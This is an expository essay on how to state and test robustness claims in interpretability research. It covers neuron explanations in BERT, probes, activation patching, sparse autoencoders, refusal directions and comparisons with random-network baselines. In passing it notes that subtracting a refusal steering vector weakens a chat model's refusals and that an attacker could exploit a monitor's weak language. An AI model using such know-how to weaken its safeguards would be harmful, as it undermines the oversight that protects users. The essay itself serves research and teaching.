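# Checking robustness claims in interpretability research

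## Interpretability methods, default settings and what "robust" means

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design the training process but not the inner workings it produces, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test whether the proposal is correct. Robustness belongs to the testing step, because a proposal that fits one collection of texts may fail on the next, as happened in a study of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

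### One neuron in three collections of text

BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and each position in that list is a neuron. Researchers often interpret a neuron by running many sentences through the model, sorting them by the neuron's value and taking any theme shared by the top sentences as its meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On that evidence, the neuron seems to detect song titles, or perhaps questions about them.

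The team then ran the same model, unchanged, on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. The top sentences for neuron 221 now opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences instead described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket, or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

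Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. The study covered 624,712 sentences, including a second Wikipedia sample, and pairs of annotators read them in sets of ten. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), against 4 of 29 random sets (14%), so they were not simply imagining themes. But the themes changed with the collection, and each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

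Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect to three causes. The four collections occupy such separate regions of BERT's internal space that a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and the few at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

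Some of what BERT's neurons encode does hold across collections, although reading a neuron's top ten sentences from one collection is a poor way to find it. The same study tracked how often each of 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared as a neuron's value rose through five bands. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, also far more than expected by chance.

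Later papers apply this lesson in different ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites the BERT result as a reason to choose the dataset carefully or to confirm an explanation on several datasets. *NeuronScope* (2026) pools top-scoring text from two sources (a million chatbot conversations and a large web crawl) and counts how many concepts each neuron responds to. Pooling widens the sample but does not by itself show whether an explanation holds in each source.

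### The basic methods

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for a given input, such as the value of neuron 221 on a sentence about Eric Clapton. Almost every interpretability method either reads activations or changes them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. A deception probe, for instance, might take the activations of one layer while a model answers a question and estimate whether the answer is a lie. Some probes predict a quantity instead. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used them to recover places and dates from the activations of Llama-2 models. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

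In ablation, researchers replace part of a network's activations with zeros, an average or values from another input to see what changes. For example, some components of small transformer models, called "induction heads", help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that ablating them weakens the model's ability to pick up patterns from the prompt.

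Activation patching is a more targeted version and uses two prompts. Suppose the "clean" prompt asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in and the "corrupted" prompt asks the same about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the stored value, and checks how far the answer moves from Rome back towards Paris. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the usual score for a component k as a difference:

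Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k patched) − F(corrupted run)

F is a metric the researcher chooses, often the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. A large Δ(k) counts as evidence that component k contributes to the behaviour.

Researchers repeat this over many components to identify a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they think carries out a particular task. In a two-layer model, one circuit connects an induction head to an earlier head that copies information about each token to the next position. Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces what the full model does.

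Single neurons are hard to use in such accounts because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to avoid this problem. An SAE is a second network trained to represent the first network's activations using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, such as words of praise.

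A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding one well-known steering vector makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

### What a default setting fixes

Researchers must make many decisions before any of these methods produces a number. A condition is any combination of these decisions, and the default setting is the condition in which researchers first tested a method. The table lists the main decisions, with an illustrative default and an equally defensible alternative for each.

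| Choice | Possible default | Equally defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Questions from Quora | Sentences from Wikipedia or from novels |
| Prompt format | The bare name of a city | The same name inside a question |
| Model and layer | Final layer of BERT | An earlier layer, or another model |
| Metric | Logit difference | Probability of the correct answer |
| Ablation type | Replace with zeros | Replace with an average, or with values from another input |
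| Parameters | One dictionary size for an SAE | A dictionary twice as large |
| Random seed | One training run | Several runs with different seeds |

Some of these choices matter little. Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with raw activations, and got broadly the same top sentences when they rescaled the activations to a common length. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* put different prompts before the place names, including some that asked for the location or hinted at the country. For its largest model, this made little or no difference to the probes.

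Other choices change the answer. Lan and colleagues warn that switching from logits to probabilities can reverse the ranking of important components, and that some ways of corrupting a prompt produce spurious scores by pushing activations into states the model never normally reaches. Dictionary size also matters. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. It is hard to tell beforehand which choices will change the answer. The BERT result held up under rescaling but failed on new text, so someone who had tried only rescaling would have thought it was robust.

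### Three things called "robust"

The word "robust" attaches to three different things in this literature: the model, the explanation and the method.

A model is robust when its behaviour stays stable, for instance when it refuses a dangerous request however the user words it. Researchers can measure this without interpretability, by trying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and looking only at the model's outputs.

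An explanation is robust when it stays the same under changes that ought to make no difference. Barez and colleagues call this stability, and their examples of such changes are random seeds, small parameter changes and paraphrases of the input. One of their measures is the gap between the highest and lowest results across a set of parameter settings, divided by the average. If a circuit scores 0.9 in its default setting and 0.8 and 0.4 in two others, the sensitivity is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or about 0.71. Zero would mean that the settings made no difference. The measure is useful only if the settings differ enough, since nearly identical settings will give a low figure for almost any result.

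A method is robust when it keeps working in new conditions, whether or not it returns the same explanation each time. A deception probe that fails to detect deception in a new style of text is not robust, however well it scored before. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Léo Dana wrote that researchers do not know whether their models or their tools will generalise to new situations. Dana added that people often take findings for granted although nobody has fully evaluated their robustness, which is a weaker claim than saying that the findings are wrong.

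A robustness claim in interpretability is a claim that a result about an explanation or method holds, within a stated tolerance, over a stated range of conditions. The model's own stability is a separate matter, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences. If a paraphrase flips a model's answer from right to wrong, an accurate account of the computation should change too, so the change shouldn't count against the explanation. An explanation can also stay the same when it should change. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, can look just as plausible after researchers have randomised the classifier's weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes.

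A method and the explanations it produces can also differ in robustness. Circuit discovery may work on two tasks but return a different faithful circuit for each. Conversely, a direction in activation space may serve one purpose and fail at another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that classify accurately even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. It also cites circuits whose ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test set but which prove brittle when the inputs change.

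The BERT study used the same model throughout, so it did not test the model's stability. The explanation "neuron 221 detects song titles" failed when the text changed. The method, reading the top-activating sentences, still produced what looked like clear themes in every collection, so the failure was hard to notice from any single collection.

### Why researchers test in one setting

The most obvious reason for not varying the settings is the time and money it takes. Seven choices with three options each give 2,187 conditions, and some of those require training a new SAE or running a new round of human annotation. Joshi and colleagues note that running interventions even once takes many experiments and requires people to label the outputs. Barez and colleagues also point to researcher time and slower iteration. These demands explain why nobody runs the full grid, but they are a weaker excuse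 for varying nothing, since several checks take little extra work. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that resampling the data can reuse activations a researcher has already stored.

The need for comparability also encourages researchers to reuse the same settings. Anyone with a new method wants to show that it beats the old one, and the comparison is only fair if both run on the same model, data and metric. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly right, but not comparable because their experimental methods differed. Shared benchmarks help with this problem, but they can also make one setting the default for a whole field.

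Researchers who start from a published code library inherit many of their other settings from it. Bolukbasi and colleagues represented each sentence by the activations at a special token that BERT adds to the input. They knew of other ways but said they chose this one because it was the default in the widely used HuggingFace library and the original BERT paper had used it. They also checked that the resulting representations formed coherent clusters. That was reasonably careful, but many such decisions pass from project to project without anyone stating or checking them.

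Selective reporting is also a problem, and a less innocent one. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report carefully chosen examples, or tasks on which the method does well, and leave out failures and coverage. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for neurons in the older model GPT-2. More than 1,000 of the explanations tracked their neuron's behaviour closely (a correlation of at least 0.8), but the explanations failed for the vast majority of neurons. A paper that printed only twenty of the good explanations would badly mislead readers without saying anything false.

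A test in one setting can still show that an effect exists, which is useful in exploratory work. Lan and colleagues want stricter auditing, but they also think a new field benefits from a free-form phase. The problems come from how people later describe the result.

### How a default result becomes an overstatement

A circuit study's finding can lose its conditions one at a time as it is summarized, without anyone lying. For example, the methods section might report that ablating certain attention heads in one small model, with one type of ablation, lowered the logit difference on a few hundred prompts built from a template. The results section shortens this to an effect "on the task". The abstract presents the heads as the circuit for the task, and a later paper cites the study as evidence of how language models do such tasks. Most people read a version with none of the original conditions.

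According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers use circuit discovery to show that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour, but the evidence supports only the claim that ablating the circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts. They apply the same reasoning to refusal. Showing that an intervention alters refusals under the tested conditions does not establish that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks.

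It is unclear how common this is. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers for a related omission, the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the evidence. None had a section setting out these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all, and seven offered no test that could have counted against the claim. A second audit of 30 papers, with two independent coders, also found no dedicated section, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any section in the body of a paper. They also disagreed often about what counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu chose both samples by hand and say that these cannot establish how widespread the problem is. Omitting causal assumptions also differs somewhat from omitting test conditions. The larger audit does cover what most readers and reviewers see first, and Lan and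 colleagues similarly point out that an experiment's headline result often doesn't show the details needed to judge it.

Even a careful paper's abstract can suggest a broader scope than its experiments tested. The abstract of the BERT paper warns about "individual neurons in the network", but its systematic experiments covered only the final layer of one version of BERT. The paper reports that an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same effect, and it leaves a proper analysis of earlier layers and other sentence models to future work.

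## Stating the claim and listing the conditions it covers

"This direction represents refusal" is a typical loose claim in interpretability. It summarises the real finding behind the refusal steering vector mentioned earlier. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. The first demonstration was in English.

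The loose claim leaves open which refusals, languages and models it covers, and what "represents" means. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why these details matter. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared the angles between them. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for unclear requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along the different directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often. So whether refusal has several directions or something closer to one depends on whether we compare their angles or the effects of steering.

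### Writing a claim that can fail

A testable claim specifies the quantity measured, the range of conditions, the method for summarising the scores and the comparison that determines whether the claim passes.

For the refusal direction, the quantity could be how much the refusal rate on harmful prompts falls when researchers remove the direction. If a model normally refuses 95% of these prompts and refuses 5% without the direction, the score is 0.90. The range could be ten named languages, with the same model and layer, and the same prompts translated into each language. The summary could be the lowest of the ten scores or their average. The comparison could be the English score minus an acceptable loss.

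In symbols, m(s) is the score in condition s, s0 is the default setting, S is the range of conditions and e is the tolerance. A result is robust within e over S when:

lowest m(s) in S ≥ m(s0) − e

This assumes that higher scores are better. For an error rate, the highest value in S must be no more than m(s0) + e.

Suppose the refusal direction scores 0.90 in English, 0.88 in each of eight other languages and 0.30 in a tenth. With a tolerance of 0.10, a claim about every language in S fails because the tenth score is below 0.80. A claim about the average over S passes because the average is 0.824. A reader who sees only the word "robust" can't tell which claim the researcher tested.

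The average suits a user who will meet the conditions in known proportions and can tolerate an occasional bad one. The worst case is safer when someone else chooses the condition. If a safety monitor fails in one language, for example, an attacker who finds out can write in that language. The average also depends on how many easy conditions the list contains. Adding ten more languages that each score 0.88 would raise the average in the example to 0.852, while the failing language would still score 0.30.

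Researchers can make a worst-case claim pass by leaving out a hard condition, but not by adding easy ones. The refusal direction, for example, would pass without the tenth language. They should therefore write down the set of conditions S and the allowed loss e before they see the scores, and choose e according to how much loss the intended use can tolerate. A larger S makes the claim stronger and easier to refute.

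A useless method can satisfy the definition. For example, a deception probe with an AUROC of 0.5 (no better than chance) in every condition is robust with a tolerance of zero. The claim should therefore also include a minimum score or a baseline to beat. For the refusal direction, the baseline could be the effect of removing a random direction.

### Which models the claim covers

S also has to name the models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that the field has no clear idea what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and a difference in any of these might change the mechanism.

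It is also unclear what it means for two models to have "the same mechanism". The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same thing in both. Trott suggests five things that could match instead: what a component does, how deep in the network it is, when it appears during training, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight space it occupies.

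A claim can hold in one of these senses and be much weaker in another. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of small open models, using four model sizes and nine training runs from different random seeds for each size. Across all 36 models, this kind of attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The position of the heads varied considerably more than the timing, especially between model sizes. The timing results also held under a second measure of attention to the previous token, but the position results did not. Trott notes that measuring where the heads attend isn't enough to establish what they do for the model.

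### What kind of evidence the claim needs

Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their main example is refusal.

| Evidence | Question | What it licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding (association) | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
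| Intervening | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

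Decoding is the weakest evidence because something else may explain the correlation between the activations and the behavior. If most refused prompts in a dataset mention weapons, a probe can predict refusal by detecting weapons. The probed layer would then carry information about the topic, and the model could compute refusal elsewhere.

An intervention deals with that problem because the researcher makes the change and observes the result. But it shows only that the change is sufficient to shift behaviour. Other pathways might have the same effect, and a steering vector may mix several concepts. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to patch in both directions, restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean one. This tests sufficiency and gives some evidence on necessity, but it can't establish that the component is the only mechanism.

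Joshi and colleagues think current methods largely cannot verify counterfactual claims. To evaluate a counterfactual in Pearl's scheme, a researcher has to infer the background factors behind the observed run, change one variable, and predict the outcome with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching makes the change but doesn't provide the causal model that the other two steps require.

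That seems too strict for claims about raw activations. A network's computation is normally deterministic once the prompt and any random seed used for sampling are fixed, so a researcher can rerun the prompt with one activation changed and see what the network would have done. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compatibly describes networks as causal models whose only outside factor is the input.

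The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept. To show that a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, researchers must first know which activations amount to recognising harm. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so an edit that restores refusal may not change the model's assessment of harm.

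A claim's rung on the ladder doesn't depend on how wide its range S is. For example, a counterfactual result for a single jailbroken prompt is on the top rung even though its S contains only one condition, while a result from a probe tested in forty languages has a wide S but is still on the bottom rung.

Causal claims that are stronger than the method supports seem common, although the exact rate is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. In a typical case, a paper used activation patching and then wrote of "the circuit". The figure fell to 47.0% when they excused claims that relied only on conventional phrasing, and they describe the range of 47% to 54% as their robust conclusion.

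That range is too narrow. A language model did the original annotation, and when the team reran it in an automated process with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Seven language models also agreed only moderately on how strong each claim's wording was. Joshi and colleagues stress that the audit measures how readers could interpret the wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

### Four kinds of failure

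*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility. Each problem needs a different check, and adding conditions to S won't fix all of them.

**Estimation error** is variation due to limited data or to choices such as the random seed. It also covers false positives from running many tests. Someone who correlates 200 components with sentiment and accepts every result with p < 0.05 should expect about ten false positives if none of the components is related to sentiment. The standard statistical remedies are correcting for the number of tests, repeating the analysis with new seeds and resampled data, and reporting the spread of the results.

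**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits badly. Suppose a property is present when exactly one of two features is active, and all four combinations of the features are equally common. A linear probe on the two features can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 75% however much data it has. A paper can check for misspecification by reporting the error that remains under the best explanation. If a more flexible probe does much better, the linear form is probably the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using this remaining error to study whether models represent concepts as directions at all.

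**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper illustrates it with a tiny network in which the input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set every node outside it to 0. The circuit containing only A, the one containing only B, and the one containing both all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out the correct answer (both nodes) and leaves a tie between A and B.

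Researchers can separate the candidates by running a test for which the candidates predict different outputs. If researchers force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the B-only circuit predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way. These tests were easy to find because the example's designers knew about both pathways. In a large network, finding interventions that separate the candidates is an open problem, and researchers who can't find them should report all the explanations that fit. Refusal may be such a case, since *Minionese* cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which infinitely many directions can mediate it.

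**A mismatch between measure and claim** occurs when researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. Suppose a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, and a paper reports that layer 12 computes sentiment. Even if the probe reached 92% on every dataset in S, the claim would still lack support. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues that found that probe accuracy did not correlate with how much a property mattered to the model's task. The direct check is to measure what the claim is about, here by altering the sentiment information and seeing whether the output changes. Running the same probe on an untrained network can also expose a mismatch, because it shows how accurate the probe is when the network has learned nothing.

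### Choosing the default by its score

A robustness claim compares every condition with the default score, m(s0), so an inflated default score distorts every comparison. The score is likely to be inflated when researchers try several settings and adopt the one that scores best as the default.

Suppose a researcher tries a probe at ten layers, and its true accuracy is 0.80 at every one. Each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, so some layers score above 0.80 by luck and others below. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score will therefore average:

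0.80 + (1.54 × 0.03) ≈ 0.846

The researcher would adopt a layer that is no better than the rest and report an accuracy almost five percentage points too high. The inflation grows with the number of settings. The best score would average 0.817 with two settings, 0.835 with five and 0.861 with thirty.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. The ten equal layers are therefore a severe case. The shortfall also shrinks if the researcher scores all the layers on the same test examples, because part of the noise is then common to all of them and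 can't affect which one scores highest.

Picking the best-scoring layer is fine if the researcher then re-measures it on examples that played no part in the choice. In the example, the new score would average 0.80. When fresh examples are scarce, a statistical adjustment can help. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method moves each estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the differences between settings look like noise.

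Noise also lowers the worst of the ten scores, which averages 0.754, while the highest averages 0.846. A researcher who compared the two would find an average gap of 0.092 and, with a tolerance of 0.05, would usually conclude that the probe was fragile, even though it works equally well at every layer. Re-measuring only the default cuts the average gap to about 0.046, which is close enough to the tolerance that the probe would still often fail by chance. Using four times as much data for each layer would halve the noise and reduce this gap to about 0.023.

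## Comparing the result with untrained networks and random baselines

Suppose a probe for sentiment in film reviews scores 0.80, and scores 0.80 again on fresh examples. Lucky selection no longer explains the score, but the network's training may not explain it either. A network with random weights still turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different numbers, and a probe can learn from those numbers which reviews are negative. A null baseline is the same analysis run where the claimed structure is absent, for example on a network with random weights. It shows how much of the score the researcher would have got without that structure.

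### Running the comparison

The researcher first decides what structure the claim is about and builds a null baseline that lacks it. They run the same pipeline on the baseline, with the same inputs, layers, probe, scoring and selection steps. A researcher who kept the best of ten layers in the trained network has to do the same in each random network, because picking the best layer inflates both scores. The researcher then reports the difference between the real and baseline scores, along with both raw scores.

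*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple test of whether the difference could be chance. The researcher builds B null networks, scores each one, and counts how many do at least as well as the real network:

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the real score) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks reaches 0.80, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of them do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14. The test keeps false positives at the stated rate for any number of random networks, but using only a few limits how low p can go. Someone who tests 12 layers and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 12 needs a p-value of about 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks. This is practical for a probe, since random networks need no training.

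A robustness claim should also use the difference between the trained and random networks' scores instead of the raw score. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on film reviews and 0.78 on product reviews, while the average scores for random networks are 0.70 and 0.77. With a tolerance of 0.05, the raw score looks robust, but the part that depends on training falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

### Which explanation each baseline rules out

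No single null covers every claim. The table lists the main nulls and, for each, the rival explanation a researcher can reject if the real result clearly beats it.

| Null baseline | What it leaves intact | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | The words and the architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The learned vector for each token as well | The result was already present in the embeddings |
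| One block re-initialised | Every other block | This block's learned weights make no difference |
| Early training checkpoint | The structure learned up to that point | The structure appeared before the model learned the behaviour |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The probe would score this well on arbitrary labels |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Any direction would look as meaningful as this neuron |
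| Random feature directions in an SAE | The trained network and the dictionary size | Any large dictionary would score this well |

Shuffled labels are a weak baseline for most probing claims, because a probe trained on them scores about 50% on new examples, and even a probe on a random network will often beat that. Rotating the activations is useless as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction, but it suits claims about single neurons. For circuits, the usual baseline is a random circuit of the same size.

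### Saliency maps that ignored the weights

The best-known early use of such baselines was to test saliency maps for image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and compared the maps after each step with the originals. A separate experiment randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

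Maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed when layers of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. These maps looked plausible because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

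The team also retrained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image, although the networks had learned nothing general about digits.

For some methods, the result depended on the metric. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, Integrated Gradients still showed a bird's outline, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their importance stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

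The choice of task can also change the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label in the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the randomized model, so it passed the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues more generally that a method can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. The outcome of a null comparison therefore depends on its setup, and one failure on one task is not enough to reject a method.

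### Finding sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. This false result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

For comparison, the researchers passed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. They reduced each layer's activations to their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some of these components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple probe on the same random layers also predicted sentiment better than chance.

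A multiple-comparison correction should remove the correlations, which are individually weak and come from a large number of tests. It does not remove the probe's accuracy, which does not come from repeated testing. The probe is accurate because a random network preserves the identity of the words, and some words indicate sentiment.

In a larger experiment, the researchers trained sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences at each layer of the real BERT and of 100 randomised copies. At every layer, the real model's probes beat random guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. A paper that used 50% as its baseline could have reported finding sentiment at every layer.

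The experiment shows only that this probe's accuracy is poor evidence of learning, not that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample or a better way of summarising each sentence might have confirmed it.

Two other probes in the paper beat their nulls, but by less than their raw scores suggest. The first identified parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. Most of the information was already available from the words themselves. The other probe predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, and everything else was randomised. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced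 this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the spread among the random networks. So the model learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Researchers often judge an SAE by asking a language model to explain its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

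- One version had every weight matrix, including the embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- A second was the same but kept the trained embeddings.
- A third was the model as it stood before its first training step.
- A control kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time.

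For 100 features from each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read text that activated the feature and wrote an explanation. It was then given passages with some words marked, and used only the explanation to judge whether those were the words that activated the feature. The score was the AUROC of these judgements.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control, which had learned weights but no consistent inputs, stayed near chance. The control shows that the metric can fall. Since the random networks scored well with consistent inputs and no learned weights, the results also suggest that the metric responds to consistent inputs rather than to learned weights.

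The paper's title is broader than its results. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. The abstract makes the narrower claim that the scores are similar "in many settings".

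The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t, and the base-2 logarithm gives entropy in bits. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but mostly stayed low in the random ones.

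One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Such a feature can score well because it is easy to explain. Only the trained network also produced features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. The entropy of the tokens a feature responds to isn't a direct measure of abstraction, since the noise-fed control also had high entropy, but entropy and the explanation score together distinguished the networks.

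### Whether the SAE was wrong about the random network

Heap and colleagues raise one possible reply to their experiment, that the SAEs described the random networks correctly. A random network still transforms its input, and the input has structure, since any given word or topic is absent from most text.

A short calculation shows how the structure could survive. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where z lists a few active features and each column of D is the direction for one of them. A random weight matrix W turns this into:

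Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The same features are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE that recovers z from Wx has found real structure. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can add sparse structure. When they passed noise through a small random network, an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured data. They leave open which effect explains the results in full transformers.

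If the reply is right, "responds to the word trainers" is a true description of a feature in a random network. The explanation score also works as intended, because it measures whether an explanation predicts a feature's activations. But a high score is not evidence of learned computation. The experiment therefore counts against a common use of the metric, and is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs work on trained models.

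### SAEs with random parts

A different null keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active on a given token, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines from these parts:

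- The **frozen decoder** has random feature directions that never change. The encoder trains normally.
- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder again trains normally.
- The **frozen encoder** fixes at random what each feature responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

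They trained the baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same data, mainly using layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features. The headline comparisons use a design called BatchTopK, with about 160 features active per token. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing.

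Sparse probing tests whether the single most relevant feature can identify a concept such as a profession. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for instance changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but not its answer for which language is spoken there.

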